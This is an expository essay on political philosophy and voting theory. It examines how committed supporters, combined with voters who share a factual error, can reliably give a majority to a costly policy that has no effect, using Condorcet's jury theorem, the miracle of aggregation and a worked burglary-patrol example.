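# How Shared Factual Errors Can Produce a Reliable Majority for a Policy That Has No Effect

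## Majority rule as a method for reaching correct decisions

A policy that does nothing can win every time it comes to a vote, even though most of its supporters are wrong about what it does. It needs a minority who support it whether or not it works, and enough other voters who share the mistaken belief that it works. This is a puzzle for the familiar argument for democracy that large numbers of fallible voters usually reach the right decision together because their separate mistakes cancel out.

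Philosophers call an argument of that kind an epistemic defence of majority rule, "epistemic" meaning "to do with knowledge". It justifies majority rule at least partly by the tendency of majorities to reach decisions that are correct by a standard independent of the vote. The claim is usually comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* states the claim as follows: under the right conditions, democratic decisions are more reliably correct than decisions made in other ways. So a defender only needs to show that majorities are right more often than a monarch or a panel of experts would be.

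Procedural defences instead rest on the fairness of the method or the equal say it gives each person. The philosopher Peter Singer, for example, argued that people who insist on different arrangements for a life they share are each, in effect, claiming to be dictator over it, and that an equal vote is a fair compromise among those claims. A formal version of the procedural defence goes back to a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. As Waldron (2014) explains in an article on why courts decide by bare majorities, majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It produces a decision unless there is a tie, it favours neither option in advance, it gives each vote as much weight as possible towards the option it supports, and it gives no person's vote more weight than another's. None of these conditions concerns truth, so a voting rule could meet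 all four and still choose the useless policy every time.

Asking why a group shouldn't just toss a coin helps show which kind of defence of majority rule someone holds, since a toss is quicker and cheaper than a vote and just as decisive. Waldron reports that colleagues gave him two replies. One was epistemic, that a coin has no connection with the merits of the case, and the other was procedural, that a toss would be unfair. Many people would give both replies, and some theories combine them. The philosopher David Estlund holds that democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures do better than chance, since otherwise a lottery would serve as well. The coin is also a useful benchmark for majority rule because it would at least reject a useless policy half the time.

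One utilitarian defence of majority rule is that a vote picks out the option that benefits the most people. As Waldron notes, this assumes that voters are well enough informed to work out what would benefit them, so the argument depends on the accuracy of their beliefs even though it does not mention a correct answer. An argument by the jurist Hans Kelsen would hold even if every voter were misinformed. According to Novak's summary in *Majority Rule* (2014), Kelsen argued that majority rule maximises autonomy because more people live under a decision they voted for than under one they voted against.

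### What counts as the correct decision

An epistemic defence of majority rule requires that one option be correct regardless of who votes and how. In politics this is contentious. Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered the main theorem in this field in the 1950s, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. Novak similarly objects that the epistemic argument cannot cover moral decisions, because factual rightness is not the relevant test for them. Sometimes the problem is only how the question is worded. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give the example of the 2016 British referendum on membership of the European Union. Voters asked whether they prefer to remain would report a preference, while voters asked whether membership is better for the country would make a judgment that could be true or false. The ballot paper asked whether the United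 Kingdom "should" remain, which people can read either way.

A policy with no effect avoids most of this dispute because it can be judged by a minimal standard. Such a policy costs something but leaves the outcome it is meant to change exactly as it was. Suppose a town votes on a patrol scheme to reduce burglary that costs each household £20 a year. A household that values the promised reduction at £50 would come out £30 ahead if the scheme worked. But the patrols do not change the number of burglaries, so the household pays £20 for nothing. Voters who care only about the result and the cost should therefore reject the scheme, however much they care about burglary.

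The cost is essential because, if the patrols were free and still useless, these voters would have no reason to vote either way. Someone who voted for free patrols in the mistaken belief that they work would do no harm by their own standards, and neither option would be correct.

The standard measures votes against what the policy actually does, not against the evidence a voter had, so a careful person who relied on a misleading report still votes incorrectly. It also applies only to people whose support depends on whether the policy works. Someone who wants patrols regardless of their effect is answering a different question. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989) point out in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, an exchange about Rousseau and Condorcet, that a vote can pool the judgment of many people only if they are all judging the same thing.

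### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical core of most epistemic defences of majority rule is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It concerns a group that decides by majority between two options, one of them correct, and it has two premises.

The independence premise is that whether one voter gets the answer right has no bearing on the probability that another does. The competence premise concerns a voter's competence, meaning the probability that they vote for the correct option on the question at hand. In the simplest version of the theorem, every voter has the same competence, and it is greater than one half. If both premises hold, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and the probability that it is right rises as the group grows (with odd numbers, to avoid ties), approaching certainty.

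The smallest case has three jurors. If each has a competence of 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is right in either case, so its probability of being right is the sum, 0.648, which is a little higher than any single juror's. With five jurors it is about 0.683.

Larger groups gain much more. The table gives the probability that a majority is right for three levels of competence.

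| Number of voters | Competence 0.45 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 10,001 | practically 0% | 98% | practically 100% |

At a competence of 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9% of the time. Individual voters are no more competent in the larger group, but the actual share of correct votes tends to stay closer to the expected 55%. The standard deviation of that share is about 5 percentage points among 101 voters, so the correct side can easily fall below half by chance. Among 1,001 voters it is about 1.6 points, and the correct side would lose only if its share fell more than three standard deviations below 55%.

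Adding voters two at a time also shows why larger groups do better. Two new voters can change the outcome only if the existing group was divided by a single vote. They turn a wrong decision into a right one if the wrong side was ahead by one and both vote correctly, and they do the opposite if the right side was ahead by one and both vote incorrectly. When competence exceeds one half, the helpful change is more likely than the harmful one, so each added pair slightly raises the chance of a correct decision.

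Dietrich and Spiekermann report that even when voters differ in competence, the probability that the majority is correct approaches one as the group grows, provided that average competence settles above one half. Each increase in size is no longer guaranteed to help, however, because the newcomers may be less competent than the people already voting. The independence premise is harder to relax, since voters who never speak to one another can still have read the same misleading report. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that jury theorems support democracy, but they reject the conclusion that huge electorates are nearly infallible, which they trace to two premises that cannot both be justified at once.

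Waldron has a different reservation, that the theorem is arithmetic and contains nothing about knowledge. It works equally well for balls drawn from an urn. If each of many independent opinions is more likely than not to have some property, a majority of them will almost certainly have it, whether that property is truth or long-windedness.

If voters' competence is below one half, the result of Condorcet's jury theorem reverses, so the majority is less reliable than a single voter and larger groups do worse than smaller ones. At a competence of 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right less than once in a thousand votes. A town of 1,001 such people would be right far more often if it tossed a coin or let one randomly chosen resident decide. Condorcet knew this, and it made him wary of big assemblies. In a passage that Waldron quotes, he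 wrote that "a very numerous assembly cannot be composed of very enlightened men", and he expected that on many questions its members would be more likely wrong than right.

Competence below one half arguably cannot last, because someone who discovers that their judgments are worse than a coin toss can become competent by reversing all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann count this as a theoretical reason to doubt systematic incompetence. The argument seems good for a long run of questions on which people learn how they did. It is weaker for a single question, because a person who knew they were probably wrong about the patrols would already have changed their mind, and a voter who is right about most things may well be wrong about this one.

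### The miracle of aggregation

The jury theorem assumes that voters are each, or at least on average, more likely to be right than wrong. A related argument is meant for electorates in which almost everyone is uninformed. Economists commonly use the term "rational ignorance" to explain why voters might be so uninformed, since one vote is so unlikely to change the result that becoming informed is not worth the effort. The miracle of aggregation is the claim that this ignorance does little damage because the errors of uninformed voters are random and cancel out, leaving informed voters to decide the result.

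If 900 of 1,000 voters toss coins and the other 100 know the answer, the correct option gets about 450 votes from the coin-tossers and 100 from the informed voters, or 55% of the total. It fails to win a majority only if 400 or fewer of the coin-tossers choose it, and the chance of that is about one in 2,000. An electorate in which 90% of voters are ignorant therefore almost always makes the same choice as a fully informed one. The 55% matches the figure in the jury theorem because the average competence of this electorate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.55. The coin-tossers add random variation to the result but don't systematically favor either option.

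The economist Bryan Caplan, a critic of the argument, presents a starker version in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006). He supposes that 99% of the electorate vote at random and 1% are well informed. Each candidate gets about 49.5% of the vote from the random voters, so whoever wins over most of the informed 1% wins the election. This result is reliable only in a large electorate. If the informed voters all agree, their candidate wins about 84% of the time with 10,000 voters and is practically certain to win with a million.

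The best-known defenders of the idea in political science are Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, above all in *The Rational Public*, their book on half a century of American opinion surveys. They apply it to poll answers as well as votes. A person's answer to a survey question may be partly random and may change from one month to the next, but under the right conditions these fluctuations are independent of one another and tend to cancel out in the percentage of the public that favours a policy. They argue that what remains is stable and meaningful.

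Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, collective opinion never moved by as much as 6 percentage points, which is roughly the movement needed to rule out sampling error. When opinion did move, the change usually made sense in light of events. Support for a military response rose, for instance, after reports of an attack on American forces. These findings are good evidence that the public doesn't answer at random, but much weaker evidence that it is right. A mistake that most people share would produce equally stable percentages, and those percentages would respond just as sensibly to whatever people had heard. Scott Althaus, in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, also found little direct evidence that collective opinions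 are any better than the individual opinions they combine.

Page and Shapiro accepted that the information reaching the public can be false or slanted, most obviously in foreign affairs, where news organisations depend heavily on official sources. In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, Caplan contrasts their position with the stronger view of the economist Donald Wittman, who holds that voters discount the bias in what they hear, so the electorate as a whole stays right on average even when its information is unbalanced.

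The electorate of 1,000 illustrates how much depends on this disagreement. The 100 informed voters win only because the other 900 split almost evenly. If 56% of the 900 favour the wrong option instead of 50%, the correct option loses with 496 votes, 396 from this group and 100 from the informed voters.

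## How committed supporters and mistaken voters add up to a majority

In that electorate of 1,000, the correct option lost because 56% of the uninformed voters favored the same wrong option. A useless policy can win with a smaller share of mistaken voters if some people will vote for it whether or not it works.

### The support formula

Suppose the town votes again on its burglary patrols, which cost each household £20 and prevent no burglaries. Some residents, the committed supporters, back the patrols regardless of their effect on burglary, perhaps because they work for the security firm or like seeing uniformed guards on the street. Their share of the electorate is m. The rest are conditional voters, who back the patrols only if they believe the patrols prevent enough burglary to justify the cost. The mistaken share, e, is the fraction of conditional voters who wrongly believe this.

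If everybody votes, the share of the vote that goes to the patrols, S, is

S = m + (1 − m)e

The committed supporters contribute m. The conditional voters make up 1 − m of the electorate, and a fraction e of them add their votes by mistake. The patrols win if S is greater than one half, which happens when

e > (1/2 − m) / (1 − m)

The table gives the level that the mistaken share has to exceed.

| Committed supporters (m) | Threshold for the mistaken share (e) | The same voters as a share of the whole electorate |
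|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 20% |

The threshold falls as committed support grows because opponents of the patrols can get votes only from conditional voters. If 20 people in every 100 are committed, opponents need 50 of the other 80 to tie, so 62.5% of conditional voters have to be right. Each further ten points of committed support lowers the threshold by more than the last, from about 6 points for the first ten to about 9 for the third.

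These are shares of the people who vote, so turnout matters. If all 20 committed supporters in a town of 100 vote but only 40 of the 80 conditional voters do, m rises from 0.2 to one third and the threshold drops to 0.25. Ten mistaken voters among the 40 would then produce a tie, and an eleventh would give the patrols a majority.

Goodin and Spiekermann (2014), in *Epistemic Solidarity as a Political Strategy*, already derived an expression of the same form for a conflict between two groups with opposed interests, which they call the Elites and the Masses. If the Elites vote as a bloc while the Masses each follow their own judgment, the Elites' option gets every Elite vote plus the votes of those in the Masses who mistake their own interests. Even without a bloc, the more reliably the Elites vote for their own interests, the more reliably the Masses must do the same for their option to be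 the likelier winner. If the Elites are one fifth as numerous as the Masses and each has a 70% chance of voting for their own interests, each of the Masses needs a better than 54% chance of doing so. If the Elites never erred, that threshold would be 60%.

Goodin and Spiekermann asked which of two groups gets its way. The case of a policy that does nothing extends their algebra and an older example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, and is not an established, named theorem.

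### A town of one hundred voters

For example, suppose a town has 20 committed supporters and 80 conditional voters, of whom 36 wrongly believe that the patrols work. The mistaken share of conditional voters is 36/80, or 0.45, above the threshold of 0.375. The patrols win by 56 votes to 44. If only the conditional voters had taken part, the patrols would have lost by 44 to 36.

Suppose for now that the committed supporters know the patrols don't prevent burglary and want them anyway. Then 36 of the 56 supporters, or 64%, are mistaken about what the patrols do, although only 36 of the 100 residents are. In a poll of the whole town taken at the time of the vote, 64 people would say that the patrols don't work, even though 56 voted to pay for them.

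This assumption is probably too kind to the committed supporters, since it is easy to believe in a policy one already wants. If they are mistaken at the same rate as everyone else, 9 of the 20 also think the patrols work, so 45 residents are mistaken, and they make up 80% of supporters. If all 20 think so, all 56 supporters are mistaken, and so is most of the town. The vote stays at 56 to 44 in every case, because committed supporters vote for the patrols whether or not they think they work. Dropping the assumption therefore strengthens the claim that most supporters are mistaken. But the claim that only a minority of residents are mistaken fails once 14 of the 20 committed supporters share the false belief.

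Each conditional voter in this town has a competence of 0.55, meaning that 44 of the 80 vote correctly. If everyone had that competence, Condorcet's theorem would make a large electorate almost certain to be right. But the theorem depends on the average competence of everyone who votes, and the committed supporters have a competence of zero on this question because they never vote against the patrols. The average is therefore 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.44. In a town of 1,001 voters with the same proportions and independent errors, the correct side would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning.

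The committed supporters score zero even though they have made no mistake, which may seem unfair. *Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen, 2013), a doctoral thesis on majority rule, distinguishes end-competence from jury competence. A voter's end-competence is the probability that they pick the option that serves their own aim, while their jury competence is competence in the sense used so far. Someone whose interests are opposed to the majority's, and who identifies those interests correctly 75% of the time, has an end-competence of 0.75 and a jury competence of 0.25. The committed supporters of the patrols are an extreme case, with an end-competence of 1 and a jury competence of 0.

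Berndt Rasmussen also proves that conflicting interests do no harm by themselves. If everyone has the same amount at stake and the same probability, above one half, of identifying the option that serves them, then average competence, measured by the majority's interests, is also above one half. She notes that Miller published an equivalent result in 1986. In the town of 100, this condition would hold if the committed supporters were as unreliable as the conditional voters and picked the option they wanted only 55% of the time. On average, the patrols would then get 11 votes from the committed supporters and 36 from the conditional voters, and would lose with 47.

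The committed supporters are decisive because they have an easier question to answer. They only need to know whether they want the patrols, while the conditional voters have to work out whether patrols reduce burglary.

In very small groups, unlike in large electorates, the majority can be right more often than not even when the voters' average competence is below one half. Berndt Rasmussen borrows an example from Grofman, Owen and Feld in which three voters have competences of 0, 0.72 and 0.72. Their average is 0.48, yet the majority is right with a probability of 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.518, because the two better voters win whenever both are right. A committee of one committed supporter and two fairly good conditional voters would therefore reject a useless policy slightly more often than not.

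The committed supporters' gains might also count in the policy's favour. Suppose each of the 20 supporters gains £50 from the patrols after paying the £20 charge, while each of the other 80 residents loses £20. The gains total £1,000 and the losses £1,600, so the town is worse off overall. If each supporter gained more than £80, the gains would exceed the losses, and a utilitarian might call adopting the patrols correct even though they do nothing about burglary. It would still be a mistake by the standard of the conditional voters, who thought they were paying for fewer burglaries.

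Berndt Rasmussen defends a voting rule that accounts for such differences by giving people votes in proportion to their stakes. Her rule reliably picks the option with the greater total benefit if people vote for what benefits them, but 36 people in this town do not. If each committed supporter gained £50, they would get two and a half times as many votes as a conditional voter, and the patrols would win with 66% of the vote instead of 56%.

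### When most of the majority is mistaken

The 64% figure is an instance of a general result. The mistaken supporters make up (1 − m)e of the electorate, which is the same as S − m. They are more than half of the policy's supporters when S − m is greater than S/2, and this simplifies to

S > 2m

A policy wins when S is above one half. If m is below one quarter, 2m is below one half, so mistaken voters make up most of any majority for the policy, however large or small. With a larger committed group, it depends on the margin. If 30 of the 100 residents are committed and the patrols win with 55 votes, only 25 of those votes rest on a mistake. In that case, mistaken supporters outnumber committed ones only when the patrols get more than 60 votes.

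With more committed supporters, a useless policy is therefore easier to pass, and its supporters are better informed on average. About 80% of a bare majority is mistaken about what the policy does when m is 0.1, compared with about 40% when m is 0.3.

### Committed opponents and correct votes for false reasons

Some people might oppose the patrols whether or not they work, for example because they dislike being watched. Let o be the share of these committed opponents. The conditional voters are now 1 − m − o of the electorate, and support becomes

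S = m + (1 − m − o)e

When the two committed groups are the same size, they cancel out, and the patrols win only if more than half of the conditional voters are mistaken. With 20 committed residents on each side and 60 conditional voters, if 45% of the conditional voters are mistaken, the patrols get 20 + 27 = 47 of the 100 votes and lose.

If the committed groups are unequal, the patrols win when committed supporters outnumber committed opponents by more than correct conditional voters outnumber mistaken ones. In the original town, committed supporters led by 20 and correct conditional voters led by 8. A group of committed opponents can reverse the result even if it is smaller than the group of committed supporters. With the mistaken share at 0.45, opponents making up a little over 13% of the electorate would offset supporters making up 20%, because the correct side already has a small lead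 among the conditional voters.

The model therefore needs an imbalance in committed votes, and whether one exists depends on the policy. An imbalance seems likely when a few people get a visible benefit and everyone else pays a small charge, because few people would have a reason to oppose such a policy unconditionally. On questions that divide people by party, both sides may have similar numbers of committed voters, and the model then gives no special advantage to the useless option. Committed opponents don't affect the composition result, which depends only on S and m.

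Conditional voters can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose that, of the 44 who vote against the patrols, 24 think that patrols make burglary worse by showing thieves which streets are unguarded at a given hour. Only the other 20 know that the patrols have no effect. The result is still 56 to 44, and the competence of the conditional voters is still 0.55, because competence is the share who vote correctly, and these 24 vote correctly for a false reason. Yet 60 of the 80 conditional voters now believe something false about the patrols. Someone who thinks that the patrols prevent a burglary or two, but not enough to be worth £20, also votes correctly for a false reason.

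A competence of 0.55 can therefore describe people who mostly understand the policy or people who mostly don't, which illustrates Waldron's complaint that the jury theorem contains nothing about knowledge. The difference also matters to anyone hoping to change the result by correcting errors. Persuading all 24 that the patrols are harmless would change no votes, since they would still have no reason to pay £20, but correcting 7 of the 36 who think that the patrols work would defeat the scheme by 51 votes to 49.

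### Wolff's mixed-motivation problem

The published example closest to the patrol vote is Wolff's, which appeared in the journal *Analysis* in 1994. Wolff was concerned with people who answer different questions when they take part in the same vote. In *Who Should Rule?*, a chapter of his 1996 introduction to political philosophy, he imagines the residents of a student house voting on whether to allow smoking in a space they share. Some vote according to whether they would like it. Others vote according to whether it ought to be allowed, so some smokers vote against smoking because it harms other people, and some non-smokers vote for it because they think individuals should decide for themselves. No one can tell from the count what most residents want or what most of them think is right. Wolff calls this kind of voting "a mess" and suspects that it is normal.

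In Wolff's 1994 example, option A is in the interests of 40% of voters and option B is in the interests of the other 60%. In both groups, 80% believe that B is for the common good and 20% believe that A is. The 40% vote for their own interests. The 60% vote for what they believe is the common good, so a fifth of them, or 12% of the electorate, vote for A. A therefore wins with 52%, although it serves only a minority and 80% of voters believe that B is for the common good. According to Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives*, the example rests mainly on the assumption that people who vote on moral grounds can be wrong about what is morally right.

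In the support formula, m is 0.4 here and e is 0.2. With a committed group that large, a majority requires an error rate above about 0.17, so 0.2 is enough.

The two cases also differ in what the mistaken voters get wrong. In Wolff's example they are wrong about which option is for the common good, though nobody has to be wrong about what A does, and A does serve the people who vote for it out of self-interest. In the patrol vote they are wrong about cause and effect, and no one gets the promised reduction in burglary. Errors account for a larger share of the majority in the patrol vote, 36 of 56 votes compared with 12 of every 52 for A. The patrol vote also does not need a mixture of selfish and public-spirited voters, because all 80 conditional voters could be thinking only about their own homes, or all of them could be thinking about the town.

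Berndt Rasmussen argues that Wolff misdiagnosed his own example and that mixed motivation has nothing to do with the result. She credits Graham with a similar analysis in 1996. In the first part of her argument, she defines the common good as the interest of the majority and supposes that nobody makes mistakes. If everyone votes for their own interests, the majority's option wins. A majority member who switches to voting for the common good still casts the same vote, and a minority member who switches adds a vote to the majority's option. The better option therefore wins however many people switch, so mixed motives are harmless when voters are accurate.

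In the second part, she gets the same 52% without mixing motives. Everyone votes for their own interests. The 40% who benefit from A all know it, but a fifth of the 60% who benefit from B wrongly think A would serve them better. A again wins with 40% plus 12%. She concludes that error produces the result.

The first part is sound given its definition of the common good, but Wolff's students might not accept that definition. A non-smoker who votes to allow smoking out of respect for individual choice has not necessarily misjudged what most residents would prefer. If 40% of the house smoke and a fifth of the non-smokers vote this way, smoking wins with 52%, and it is not obvious that anyone has made a mistake. Berndt Rasmussen's reply works best where voters can be wrong by an agreed standard, as they can about the patrols.

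The second part shows that the result can occur without mixed motives, though they may still play a role in Wolff's version. The table keeps his numbers and beliefs and varies only each group's basis for voting, assuming that everyone knows their own interests.

| What the 40% vote on | What the 60% vote on | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests | Their interests | 40% |
| The common good | The common good | 20% |
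| The common good | Their interests | 8% |
| Their interests | The common good | 52% |

Beliefs about the common good are equally inaccurate in all four rows, but A wins in only one. In that row, the minority vote on something they know, while the majority vote on something that a fifth of them get wrong. When motives are mixed in this way, an error that is equally common in both groups takes votes from only one side.

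Berndt Rasmussen's own version needs a similar imbalance, which she gets by assuming that the 40% are never wrong about their interests. If a fifth of them were wrong too, A would get 32% of the vote from its own side and 12% from the other, and would lose with 44%. So error is necessary, but something also has to protect the minority's votes from it. In Wolff's example the protection comes from a difference in motive, and in Berndt Rasmussen's from a difference in accuracy. In the patrol vote, the committed supporters' votes are protected because their choice doesn't depend on what the patrols do.

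Later in the thesis, Berndt Rasmussen calculates the voters' average competence. The 40% always vote against the majority's interest, so their competence is 0, and the average across the electorate is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. That is below one half, so she finds the bad result unsurprising. The calculation is correct, but the problem would be easy to miss beforehand, because everyone in Wolff's electorate knows their own interests and 80% are right about the common good. A survey of their knowledge would place them well above the level the jury theorem requires. We can tell that the average is below one half only once we know which voters act on which of their beliefs. The same is true of the town of 100, where 64 residents know that the patrols are useless but only 44 vote accordingly.

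### The same beliefs under a different vote

That gap between 64 and 44 depends on what the town votes on. Bovens (2006), in *The doctrinal paradox and the mixed-motivation problem*, discusses Wolff's problem together with a puzzle about groups that can reach one decision by voting on a conclusion and the opposite by voting on its premises. The town of 100 is similarly split. If it voted on whether the patrols reduce burglary, and everyone answered honestly, the answer would be no by 64 to 36. When it votes on whether to have the patrols, the answer is yes by 56 to 44. But in the standard puzzle all members agree on how the premises bear on the conclusion, while the town's committed supporters want the patrols whether or not they reduce burglary. These supporters would also have a motive to lie about the factual question, and if all 20 did, the town would officially find by 56 to 44 that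 the patrols work.

Goodin and Spiekermann suggest a procedure that doesn't rely on the other side's honesty. The Masses first vote sincerely among themselves on which option is in their interests, then all vote for the winner in the real election. In one example with 21 Elites with a competence of 0.7 and 100 members of the Masses with a competence of 0.51, the preliminary ballot raises the Masses' chance of winning from 28% to 58%. If the Masses have a competence of 0.55, the chance rises from 56% to 84%.

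If the town's 80 conditional voters held a preliminary ballot, they would reject the patrols by 44 to 36, and the patrols would then lose the real vote by 80 to 20. But the conditional voters would have to know who they were, because if the 20 committed supporters also took part in the preliminary ballot, the result would be 56 to 44 in favour. The procedure also depends on most conditional voters being right. If 41 of the 80 were mistaken instead of 36, the procedure would turn a vote of 61 to 39 for the patrols into a unanimous one.

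## Why errors fail to cancel, however large the electorate

A mistaken share of 45% can defeat the correct side even in a large electorate where some residents overrate the patrols and others underrate them. Critics of the miracle of aggregation, the idea that such errors cancel when there are enough voters, usually reply that voters' errors are correlated, but this does not distinguish between three situations. Voters may make independent errors with no overall bias. They may share a bias on a single question, so that most errors about the patrols point the same way even though no voter's error depends on anyone else's. Or a common cause, such as a newspaper that everybody reads, may lead voters to the truth on some questions and away from it on others. A useless policy can win in all three situations, but for different reasons.

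### Random errors around the truth

Suppose each conditional voter estimates what the patrols are worth to their household in pounds. The estimate is b, the average among conditional voters, plus a random error from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The voter supports the patrols if the estimate is higher than the cost, c. The mistaken share is then

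e = Φ((b − c)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The errors are unbiased if b equals the true value of the patrols, which is zero because they prevent no burglaries.

If nobody is committed, the patrols win a majority only if e is above one half, which requires b to be greater than c. If the errors are unbiased, more than half of the estimates are below £20 however widely they scatter around zero, so a large electorate rejects the patrols, as the miracle of aggregation implies.

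When 20% of the electorate are committed supporters, the mistaken share only has to exceed 0.375. A standard normal variable has a 37.5% chance of being above 0.32, so the condition becomes

b > c − 0.32σ

With b at zero and a cost of £20, this holds if σ is above about £63. If σ is £100, 42% of conditional voters think the patrols are worth more than £20, and the patrols win with 54% of the vote. If σ is £50, only 34% think so, and the patrols lose with 48%. A cheaper scheme could win with smaller errors, and at £5 a household a σ of £16 would be enough.

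The committed supporters change which estimate is decisive. Without them, it is the median estimate, which is close to the truth in a large town. When 20 of every 100 votes already go to the patrols, the decisive estimate is the one higher than those of 62.5% of conditional voters, and random error alone puts it above the truth. The table gives the decisive estimate for other levels of committed support.

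| Committed supporters (m) | Decisive estimate among conditional voters | Condition for the patrols to win | Smallest σ at which useless £20 patrols win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th percentile | b > c | none |
| 0.1 | 56th percentile | b > c − 0.14σ | £143 |
| 0.2 | 62.5th percentile | b > c − 0.32σ | £63 |
| 0.3 | 71st percentile | b > c − 0.57σ | £35 |

In one sense, the conditional voters' errors still cancel, because their average estimate is zero, the true value. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives the general form of this principle, often called the wisdom of crowds. If many people estimate a quantity independently, without bias and with finite variance, the average of their estimates converges to the true value. But a vote records only whether each estimate is above or below £20, and the committed supporters are all on one side. Averaging everyone's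 stated estimates instead would give the committed supporters even more influence. If each of the 20 wrote down £500, the town's average would be £100.

Unbiased errors of this size are probably rare, though. If the conditional voters' estimates averaged zero with a standard deviation of £63, half of these voters would have to think the patrols do harm, and about a sixth would have to put the harm at more than £63 a household. Some people may think patrols help burglars, but for many policies almost nobody expects the opposite of the intended effect. If no estimate is below zero, every error about a useless policy is an overestimate, so the average is too high unless every estimate is correct.

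### Penrose's resolute bloc

If the patrols cost next to nothing and b is zero, the typical conditional voter is equally likely to support or oppose them, so the vote resembles a mass coin toss. In 1946, the British geneticist Lionel Penrose calculated how much power a small group has in such an electorate if its members always vote together. He called the group a resolute bloc.

Suppose r committed supporters vote alongside n people who toss coins. The coin-tossers' votes for the policy minus their votes against it average zero, with a standard deviation of √n. The policy loses only if the coin-tossers vote against it by more than r votes, so its chance of winning is about Φ(r/√n). With 200 committed supporters and 10,000 coin-tossers, r/√n is 2 and the chance is 97.7%.

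The bloc in this example is about 2% of the electorate. Among 100 coin-tossers, a bloc would need 20 members, or a sixth of all voters, to win as reliably. Among a million, it would need 2,000, or 0.2%. A bloc with the same small share of voters therefore wins more reliably as the electorate grows, because the coin-tossers' result gets closer to an even split.

The same arithmetic underlies the miracle of aggregation, in which an informed 1% decides the result. It doesn't depend on what the bloc knows, so the larger group of non-random voters usually wins. Suppose that, of 10,000 voters, 1% are informed and oppose a useless policy, 3% are committed to it, and the rest toss coins. The informed voters cancel out 100 of the 300 committed supporters, and the remaining 200 are enough for the policy to win about 98% of the time.

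A cost weakens the bloc of committed supporters, because it makes conditional voters more likely to oppose a useless policy than to support it. If 45% of conditional voters mistakenly support the policy, committed supporters must make up a little over 9% of the electorate to give it the advantage, and that percentage does not fall as the electorate grows.

### A shared bias with independent errors

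In the town, a fifth of voters are committed and each conditional voter has a 45% chance of being mistaken. The table gives the probability that the useless patrols win with these figures in towns of different sizes.

| Voters | Committed | Conditional | Mistaken votes the patrols need | Probability that the patrols win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 8 | 75% |
| 101 | 20 | 81 | 31 | 91% |
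| 1,001 | 200 | 801 | 301 | over 99.99% |

In the town of 101, the patrols get about 36 mistaken votes on average and need only 31. In the larger town, they get about 360 on average and need 301. They would lose there only if they fell about 60 votes below the average, which almost never happens by chance.

The errors behind these figures are independent once e is fixed, so each conditional voter has a 0.45 probability of being mistaken whatever the others believe. A shared influence explains why e is as high as 0.45. If the voters' estimates have a standard deviation of £50, unbiased errors would give a mistaken share of 34%, and the patrols would lose. A misleading crime statistic that raised the average estimate from zero to £14 would increase the share to 45%. Differences in how voters read the statistic can still be entirely independent.

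The patrols can also win when the shared bias is smaller than their cost. At an average estimate of £14, the typical conditional voter rightly thinks the patrols aren't worth £20. With a standard deviation of £50 and a fifth of the electorate committed, the patrols would win with an average estimate of just over £4.

The errors in this vote are independent, and the correct side would win more often if they were correlated. Suppose all the conditional voters got their opinion of such policies from one newspaper that was wrong 45% of the time. Each voter would still have a 45% chance of being mistaken, but they would all be right or wrong together, so useless policies would win 45% of the time instead of almost always. Independent errors make the result of a large vote predictable, and when the expected result is wrong, that makes the wrong result more likely.

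### Common causes that vary from question to question

Voters are better informed about some questions than others. Suppose a town votes on many useless policies, and 20% of the electorate is committed to each one. On 30% of the questions, misleading news leaves 55% of the remaining voters mistaken. On the other questions, 20% of the remaining voters are mistaken. Support for the useless policy is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55, or 64%, when the news is misleading, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.20, or 36%, when it isn't.

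A large electorate is practically certain to choose wrongly on the 30% of questions that are misleading and correctly on the rest. A randomly chosen resident would vote wrongly 44% of the time, and a group of five with one committed member would choose wrongly on about 35% of questions. With 101 voters, the error rate is already almost exactly 30%, and it would be the same with a hundred million.

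The average error rate hides this floor. Across all questions, conditional voters are mistaken 30.5% of the time, below the threshold of 37.5%. If the mistaken share were 30.5% on every question, a large electorate would reject every useless policy. But the errors are concentrated in certain questions, and a large margin of correct votes on one question cannot make up for a shortfall on another.

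In this example, voters' errors are correlated even if the voters never talk to each other. Before anything is known about a question, each conditional voter has a 30.5% chance of being mistaken about it. If one of them is mistaken, the question is more likely to be misleading, and the chance that a second is mistaken rises to 39%. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if safeguards keep the economists from communicating, they read the same bank balance sheets and use similar theories. If the balance sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will be wrong at once. A common cause can also be unrelated to the question. For example, if weather that gives people headaches makes them judge badly, it correlates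 their errors.

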